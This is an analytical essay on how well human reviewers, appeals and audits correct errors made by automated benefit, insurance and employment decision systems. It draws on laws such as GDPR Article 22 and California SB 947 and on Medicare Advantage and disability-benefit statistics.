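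The staff did less well when the score was too high. The program labelled some calls "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They dropped 34% of all the calls with this label and 43% of those that had it only because of the fault. If it was always a mistake to drop a correctly labelled call, this review would have done more harm than good unless at least about 40% of the labels were wrong.

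But judging the staff that way would be unfair, because the score estimated a child's long-term risk, while the staff had to decide whether a particular call needed an investigation. A worker could reasonably drop a call about a high-risk child if social workers had recently investigated the family. It is hard to measure *f* when nobody knows which decisions were correct. The share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56% after the staff began using the program, which suggests that staff and software did better together than staff alone, although other things may have changed too.

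De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well partly because they could still hear the call and open the original records, which were correct even when the program had misread them. The staff had also learned to do the job before the score existed. Staff hired later may not develop that skill, and the county could then lose its safeguard even if its rules stayed the same.

The screen showed the score but not the facts behind it. If the staff had seen those facts, they might have discovered the underlying fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. Instead, they corrected individual calls while the program kept producing wrong scores.

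Whether a reviewer catches mistakes also depends on the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth, while research on people rejecting good advice mostly concerns forecasts. Green's pessimism rests heavily on forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. He argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one, and that agencies usually buy these systems because they predict better than their staff. His argument applies poorly to Petrie's claim, where an officer only has to see "holiday pay" on a payslip and the danger is that the officer won't look.

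### What makes reviewers better or worse

An officer who signs forty drafts an hour has ninety seconds for each. That is too little time to open a file, find the payslip and compare it with the payroll record, so *d* will be close to zero for any error that isn't visible in the draft. More time wouldn't necessarily make officers more careful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines how pathologists use AI, found the earlier research on time pressure and automation bias inconclusive and suggested that the effect depends on the task. An agency could still time a few officers doing a proper check and set its targets accordingly.

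The effort of making a correction matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra work. In many office systems, approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a new letter and perhaps explaining the change to a supervisor. Some effort is useful, since an officer who has to give a reason will make fewer careless reversals, which lowers *f*. But an agency that asks for reasons only when officers disagree with the program lowers *d* as well. It could instead ask for one line whether the officer agrees or disagrees, naming the document that supports the result.

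Even a careful reviewer will miss the mistake if she sees only a summary that leaves out the payslip. An explanation of the program's reasoning is a poor substitute for the file. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. Explanations are more useful to Petrie, because she knows what hours she worked and can check the explanation against them.

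One promising change is to have officers decide before they see the machine's answer, which Green reports can improve the results. Suppose an officer working alone is wrong in 15% of cases and the program in 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong in 1.5% of cases, and they will disagree in 22%. If a senior officer reviews the disagreements and gets 80% of them right, the final error rate is 5.9%, lower than either the officer's or the program's. But this takes a full human decision in every case, so the agency saves no staff time. It also fails when the officer and the program both rely on the same incorrect payroll record, because they then agree on the wrong answer and the senior officer never reviews the case. An agency that can't do this for every claim could still do it for a random sample to learn what its ordinary reviewers miss.

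Reviewers also need the power to change the result, which the nurses in Arkansas lacked, and they need to be able to use it safely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that staff with throughput targets should be able to override the system without harming their careers. Accountability can help, because people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and use more information, according to *Computer Says No* (2021). But if a manager questions every reversal but no approvals, approving becomes the safe choice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that officials may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Checking a random sample of both approvals and reversals would remove much of the incentive to go along with the system.

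Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong, and an agency could keep using such cases after the training ends. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice. If a benefits agency slipped 100 files with known errors and 100 files without errors into its officers' ordinary work, it would have a rough estimate of both *d* and *f* within weeks.

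The usual alternative is to count how often reviewers overrule the machine. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as fully automated if the human agrees too often. The count identifies reviewers who approve everything, but it is otherwise a bad measure. The reviewer in the first example overrules the program in 7.5% of cases and makes its results worse. A reviewer who caught 75% of its errors and never reversed a sound decision would also overrule it in 7.5% of cases, but would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.5%.

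Green would require agencies to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable and that any planned human oversight works, and then to get public approval before using it. He accepts that better design may improve oversight, but says it is an open question by how much. His proposal would be slow, and few agencies have ever measured how often their officers are wrong without software. Even so, an agency that uses human review to justify a risky program ought to know whether the review works.

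### When a signature makes a decision human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can still automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Legislation can authorise other automated decisions with suitable safeguards.

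Regulators say an agency can't avoid Article 22 by having someone glance at each file, although the word "solely", read literally, would allow that. Green quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and from the UK's regulator that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it.

Uber cut off several drivers whom it accused of fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the software's findings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber hadn't shown that this review was much more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated. Uber had to supply the evidence, which mattered because the drivers could hardly have known what its staff did.

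The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise the agency and the lender could both avoid responsibility.

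After the SCHUFA ruling, a company has a weak defence under Article 22 of the GDPR if its human reviewer only signs off on the machine's output. If a bank clerk rejects nearly everyone with a low credit score, the score is more than advice, even though the clerk signs the letters. The ruling is less clear about a lender that follows the score in, say, 70% of cases. Companies can still use scoring under the exceptions in Article 22.

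The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying that test has to consider how far profiling produced the result. A token signature is clearly not meaningful involvement. But the Act restricts solely automated decisions less than the old law did, and generally permits them unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

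This is a fairly sensible exchange if the later review is good. But the definition of meaningful involvement applies to the original decision, and the Act doesn't specify how thorough the later human intervention must be. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful, which they could use to require access to the full file or to declare a quick check sufficient.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026, according to the Governor's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). He had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, objecting, as HR Dive reported, to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even harmless tools. From July 1, 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the basis of an automated system's output, according to CDF Labor Law's summary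 of the version the legislature passed, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). If they rely primarily on the output, a human must corroborate the decision. Employers can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

Employers must also tell the worker that they relied primarily on the system, name a contact person and describe the worker's own data on request. The state's Labor Commissioner can order remedies such as reinstatement, and a violation may bring a $500 penalty, which is too small to deter a large company.

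SB 947 requires more than a reviewer's signature, but a shallow check might satisfy it. The reviewer can corroborate the output with "other relevant supporting information" or with the same data that produced it. If a broken warehouse scanner records forty minutes of idleness, the software might recommend dismissing the worker. A manager who opens the scanner log will find the same forty minutes and could claim to have corroborated the recommendation, even though asking a colleague would have exposed the fault. The June version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed, required the reviewer to investigate independently, which would have been much harder to satisfy by checking the log alone.

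An employer could also avoid the corroboration duty by saying that the software was only one factor among several. Business groups complained that the bill was vague. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The complaint is fair as applied to the word "primarily", whose meaning employers and workers will probably dispute in the first cases.

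The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers couriers, drivers and others who get work through apps, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand written reasons for such a decision and ask the platform to review it, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

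The directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and it protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Of these four laws, only this one deals directly with the penalty reviewers may face for disagreeing with the system. It doesn't say how long a reviewer must consider a case before closing an account, so a platform might try to have reviewers simply sign off on the system's decisions. But a platform whose reviewers had ninety seconds per account would struggle to show that it had enough of them. The directive's weakness is that it binds governments, so a courier in a country that has missed the deadline for putting it into national law generally can't enforce it against a private platform.

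Proving that a review was empty may be the hardest part under any of these laws. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving a reviewer was biased towards the machine may require knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and people disagree about that on questions such as fairness in hiring. The paper sees expert testimony as the only workable proof for now, and few claimants could afford it. An empty review is easier to prove than a biased one if the agency logs which documents the officer opened and for how long. A court could then see that Reid never opened Petrie's letter, and would not have to work out what Reid was thinking.

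## How many wrong decisions does a right of appeal correct?

If Joan Petrie finds out that Daniel Reid never opened her letter, she can appeal, and a different decision-maker will probably read her payslip. But she first has to notice that something is wrong, decide that an appeal is worth the trouble and meet the deadline. Many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and wrongly refuses 10,000 people. If 5% of those people appeal, the tribunal hears 500 appeals. If 80% of those appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects 400 of the 10,000 wrong refusals, or 4%, and the other 9,600 stand.

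When 5% of wrongly refused people appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct 4% of wrong refusals (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04). A tribunal that never made a mistake would raise that share only to 5%. Persuading another 5% of the wrongly refused to appeal would double it to 8%, so an agency that wants to correct more errors should usually start with the people who don't appeal.

### Two agencies with the same success rate

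When 80% of appeals succeed, it is tempting to conclude that most refusals are wrong. These two imaginary agencies show why that doesn't follow:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal (all win) | 400 | 200 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal (all lose) | 100 | 50 |
| Success rate on appeal | 80% | 80% |
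| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 40% | 4% |

Agency B makes five times as many mistakes and corrects a much smaller share of them, but its appeal success rate is the same because that rate covers only people who appealed.

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Shavell (1995) argued that appeals are useful because losing parties, who have information about which decisions are wrong, choose whether to appeal. The higher tribunal then rehears only some of the cases, which may be cheaper than making every first decision more carefully. In the opening example, 500 hearings at $2,000 each would cost $1 million, or $2,500 for each error corrected. Spending an extra $50 on each of the 100,000 first decisions would cost $5 million, and would be better value only if it prevented more than 2,000 errors.

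If everyone with a wrong decision appealed and nobody else did, the success rate of appeals would be 100%, however many mistakes the agency had made.

Edward Schwartz objected that Shavell lets losers choose whether to appeal but takes the cases that reach the first court as given. This matters for benefits, because people with good claims may never apply to an agency known for refusing claims. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, traced the criticisms to his assumption that appeal judges infer nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. That is a sensible rule for a real tribunal, because if its members presumed that appellants were usually right, people with hopeless cases would start appealing and the presumption would become false.

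The simple sum also leaves out deterrence. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal leads to better first decisions, and that it costs little when deciders avoid the mistakes that would provoke one. When software makes the decisions, the threat has to influence whoever runs it, and a 4% chance that a wrong refusal will be overturned may not worry them much.

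### An audit of American health insurers

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance for people on Medicare, the US public program mainly for those aged 65 and over. Doctors often have to ask the insurer to approve a treatment in advance. Insurers use clinical staff and software, including AI, to decide these requests, and the published figures don't separate staff decisions from software decisions.

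In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and fully or partly refused 4.1 million of them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Insurers therefore fully or partly overturned about 9% of all refusals.

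HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general, estimates that 13.3% of the requests 15 large insurers refused in one week of June 2019 had met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval 8.9–19.3%). Experts on those rules checked 247 randomly sampled refusals, and doctors judged medical need where it mattered. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly refused about 545,000 of the 4.1 million requests they turned down in 2024, though the rate may have changed since 2019. If 80.7% of those refusals had been wrong, the total would have been about 3.3 million.

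The audit also provides an estimate missing from appeal statistics: the share of all wrongful refusals that insurers reversed. Within three months, they had reversed an estimated 343 of 1,631, or 21%, mostly after an appeal. They reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that anyone had appealed, but about four-fifths of all wrongful refusals were still in place at that point. The 21% is imprecise because it depends on a handful of sampled cases, and some reversals may have come later.

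Some successful appeals don't correct a mistake by the insurer. In 2019 insurers overturned about 6% of all refusals on appeal, but the audit found that only 2.8% of refusals were both wrong when made and later reversed. The two figures cover different insurers and periods, but the gap is consistent with KFF's suggestion that some requests first arrived without the necessary documents.

Two reports from June 2026 looked at requests for care after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers nursing facilities, and HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers rehabilitation and long-term hospitals. With the appeal rates reported by Healthcare Dive for the latter two, we can estimate how many refusals the 19 insurers overturned:

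| Type of care | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | About 33% | 43% | About 14% |
| Long-term care hospital | About 33% | 36% | About 12% |

The success rates are very different, but the share of all refusals overturned is fairly similar, because people appealed nursing refusals much less often. They had a lot to gain from appealing: KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* cites an average payment of $16,000 for a nursing stay in traditional Medicare. Yet they didn't appeal 82% of refusals. Some of those patients probably had weaker cases or found other care, but the inspector general was reasonably worried about the rest.

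KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The rules require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate the share of all refusals that were overturned. The earlier figure of 80.7% covers a different set of insurers and requests, so the fall to 67% doesn't show that appeals became harder to win.

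### Three per cent of disability decisions

A low reversal rate can mislead people too. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, covers the main disability benefit in England and Wales, which the department runs. Tribunals overturned only 3% of the initial decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025. The other 97% include awards that nobody disputed, decisions the department changed before a hearing, and refusals that claimants gave up on, so the low rate doesn't show that they were all right.

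Claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal. Only 34% of completed reconsiderations of these decisions led to an appeal, partly because some claimants had already got what they wanted. The department then conceded 19% of the appeals before the hearing. For appeals about reviews of existing awards, the figure was 45%.

By then the department had already reconsidered every one of these decisions. Claimants may have sent new evidence in some cases, but that is unlikely to explain nearly half of the appeals about award reviews. Officials probably looked harder because the case could go to a tribunal, as Shavell's theory predicts. Reconsideration seems to be a much weaker safeguard when officials don't expect a tribunal to hear the case.

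### Designing an appeal that people can use

People can't use a right of appeal if they never get the letter, as happened to many of those whose default decisions British Columbia's online tribunal cancelled. The time limit should start when the person receives the decision, and an agency should accept late appeals where its own letter hid the mistake. The tribunal also needs a deadline for deciding appeals. An 81-year-old cancer patient in the Medicare audit waited five weeks for a scan while her doctor got the refusal reversed.

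Medicare patients have an advantage over Petrie, because a doctor who has their records and a reason to want payment can appeal for them. Even so, the share of refusals appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may have less reason to fight its refusals. Petrie would need a free adviser to get similar help. If advisers raised the appeal rate in the opening example from 5% to 15%, and the extra appeals were as strong as the existing ones, the tribunal would correct 1,200 errors instead of 400.

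Shavell (2010) shows that an appeal is worthwhile for society only if the chance of reversal, multiplied by the benefit of reversing, exceeds the cost of hearing it. If a hearing costs $600 and correcting a wrongful refusal is worth $6,000, the chance must be above 10%. An agency could screen out weaker appeals, but a screener who checked only the payroll record would put Petrie's chance of winning near zero. Her appeal may also be worth more to society than to her, because it could expose a fault that affects hundreds of other people.

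The number of errors that go uncorrected also depends on who has to prove what. The Medicare auditors found that insurers had refused some requests for lack of documents when the records already in the file were sufficient. In Petrie's case, it seems fair to ask her for a reason to doubt the payroll record. Once she gives one, the agency should have to ask the employer about holiday pay, because it can do so more easily than she can.

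An agency must also decide whether to keep paying people while they appeal. Suppose 100 people appeal the loss of a $500 monthly benefit, the hearings take three months, and 80 of them win. Continued payment would cost $150,000, including $30,000 for the 20 who lose. Stopping payment would leave the 80 winners without $120,000 they were owed. Continued payment also gives people with weak cases a reason to appeal, so the success rate might fall even as the tribunal corrected more errors.

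Medicare Advantage offers some evidence on the effect of independent review, because any appeal an insurer rejects goes automatically to an outside reviewer. Medicaid plans and plans on the Affordable Care Act marketplace have no such automatic review, and in 2025 their insurers overturned 47% and 43% of appealed refusals, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested the prospect of outside review makes insurers more careful. That is plausible, though the programs cover different patients. HHS OIG found that outside reviewers overturned some refusals that insurers had upheld in 2014–16. Automatic referral also spares sick people from having to appeal twice.

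The reviewer should normally decide the case afresh and accept new evidence, because a court that checks only legality can let a reasonable mistake stand. If fresh decisions corrected 80% of errors and legality checks only 20%, the 500 appeals in the opening example would correct 400 errors with fresh decisions but 100 with legality checks.

AI could help people prepare appeals. Caputo suggests that the system that explains a refusal could also tell the claimant about deadlines, procedural steps and missing evidence. This might be the cheapest way to raise the appeal rate, but the agency would then be advising people on how to challenge its own decisions. Caputo wants safeguards against explanations written to discourage appeals. Using an adviser outside the agency would be even safer.

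More appeals would also take more staff time. A program could reasonably grant straightforward appeals and pass the rest to a human, so that only a human could reject an appeal. Petrie might then win within minutes of uploading a payslip marked "holiday pay". The agency could check a sample of the successful appeals for wrongful payments. It shouldn't send an appeal back to the model that refused the claim.

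### How much procedure is enough?

Two American constitutional cases address this question, both about people who had lost benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had stopped welfare payments and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting. Recipients were entitled to advance notice with reasons, a chance to speak in person and question witnesses, and a decision-maker who had taken no part in the original decision. They could bring a lawyer, but the state didn't have to provide one.

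The Court required less in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The Court ruled that a hearing after payments stopped was enough, even though the final decision typically took more than a year. Disability benefits didn't depend on poverty, and the Court expected doctors' written reports to settle most cases. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that George Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

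The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about the reversal rate, which ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions, depending on what they divided by. The Court said that bare statistics rarely measure fairness well. It was right to distrust those two numbers, but the second factor of its test still requires some estimate of the risk of error, and a random audit could provide one.

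The *Mathews* factors favour a small safeguard for Petrie more clearly than a full hearing. She may need the money for rent, holiday pay is a predictable source of error, and a phone call to ask about it would cost a few dollars. Her legal position is less certain than Eldridge's. He was already receiving benefits, and the Supreme Court has never directly held that first-time applicants have the same protection.

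Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is meant to put safeguards in place before anyone is refused. Federal departments must assess each system and assign it to one of four impact levels, based on how seriously its decisions could affect people's rights, health or finances and how easily the effects could be reversed. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Higher levels also require more expert review of the system.

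This is more predictable than asking a court to balance three factors years later. But departments assess their own systems, and a human who makes the final decision may catch few of the machine's mistakes. The directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision, but it doesn't create a new right of appeal. The levels also depend mainly on what happens to each person, so a system that makes a small, reversible mistake in a million cases could still get a low level.

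### Errors that nobody appeals

An agency can measure its errors directly by having auditors recheck a random sample of decisions. If they find 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about 1.9 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The true rate is therefore probably between 8.1% and 11.9%. The margin is about the same whether the agency made 100,000 decisions or ten million, so even a huge agency can run a useful audit with a sample of this size.

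But the auditors have to look beyond the file. The Medicare reviewers mostly needed to know whether the medical records supported the request, and the insurers had those records. An auditor who checked Petrie's refusal against the agency's file would find 22 hours of work recorded there and approve the refusal. To find the error, the auditor would have to contact her or her employer.

Finding 100 errors in a sample also leaves thousands of others uncorrected. Abiri argues that a credible second look must be able to fix the rules as well as individual outcomes. The agency should also reopen similar past cases, and how many wrong decisions it corrects will depend partly on whether it waits for people to ask.

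In July 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled on what counts as "social support" for someone who needs help to meet other people, part of the test for Personal Independence Payment. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) reports that the department wrote to about 275,000 people, inviting them to get in touch if they thought the part of the ruling about the timing of support affected them. About 4,800 of them, fewer than 2%, asked for a review. The department also checked about 31,000 cases in which the claimant was terminally ill or had died, without waiting for a request. Together these reviews led to about 220 payments, averaging roughly £5,900.

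Most of the 270,000 people who didn't reply to the letter were probably owed nothing, since only about 0.6% of the reviews led to a payment. But if even half that rate applied to them, about 800 people missed out. If an agency can identify the affected claims from its own records, it should reopen them itself.

Class actions help when each person has lost too little to sue alone. It makes no sense to pay a lawyer $3,000 to recover $1,500, but 400 people with that claim are together owed $600,000. Such a case can be easier to bring when the same program decided everyone's case. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together for discrimination, largely because individual managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. If one program had made them all, the women would have had a much better argument that their claims raised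 a common question. But class actions are slow. Robodebt's victims waited more than six years after the government abandoned income averaging for a court to approve their second settlement.

Somebody outside the agency also needs the power to stop faulty software. A complete shutdown would delay payments to people who qualify, so it would often be better to let the program keep approving claims and send every proposed refusal to an officer. A rule could require this whenever the lower end of an audit's range for the error rate exceeds 5%. An audit that found 100 errors in 1,000 decisions would trigger it. One that found 60 would not, because its range would start at about 4.5%, but the agency should still investigate.

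### Is one program easier to correct than a thousand officers?

Caputo argues that when a tribunal reverses a biased officer's decision, the ruling does little for people who deal with other officers, and the biased officer may not change either. But if a court orders an agency to improve an algorithm, he argues, the improvement affects every case the system handles. He acknowledges that errors can spread the same way.

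The arithmetic supports him if the agency uses successful appeals to correct its other errors. Suppose a program misreads holiday pay for 400 people a year, and each has a 4% chance of appealing and winning. On average, the first winner will be about the 25th person refused. If the agency then fixes the fault and reopens the earlier claims, one appeal can help everybody. If that appeal takes six months, about 200 more people will be refused in the meantime, but the agency can find them too. If the agency pays only the people who win, appeals will correct about 16 of the 400 errors, the same as with human officers. Australia's government did roughly this when it kept averaging incomes after losing Robodebt cases at the tribunal.

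The Medicare audit contains an example of each possibility. One insurer's system misread the dates for which the insurer had approved a cancer patient's radiation therapy. The provider disputed the refusal to pay, and the insurer updated the system. Another insurer's system failed to send certain claims to a person for checking. The insurer noticed only when the auditors asked for one of the files, and then reported that the fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. Both were ordinary programming faults. A language model may have no single line of code to repair. Retraining it could change decisions in unrelated cases, so the agency would have to test the repair on those too.

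The agency also needs data that would reveal a pattern. A contractor called naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's 2026 study, and insurers overturned 97% of its refusals that people appealed. Correcting a common fault in its reviews could help many patients. The inspector general recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor involved. Medicare's administrators did not clearly accept or reject the recommendation, but they are piloting more detailed reporting.

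Human organisations can spread corrections too, but often slowly. The British department applied the "social support" ruling to new decisions from September 2020, 14 months after the Supreme Court gave it. Software could apply a new rule overnight, but officials might still take as long to decide what the rule should be.

Caputo's proposal that courts defer to properly audited systems also depends on auditors looking beyond the agency's files. A challenger would have to identify a specific flaw, so if the auditors missed the payroll error, Petrie would have to find it herself.

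Rare errors are the hardest case for his argument. If a mistake affects only five people a year, and each has a 4% chance of winning an appeal, the first success will take about five years on average. An audit of 1,000 decisions out of 100,000 would have about a 5% chance of including any of the five. Centralising the decisions does little to help these people, who still need someone to read their evidence when they send it.
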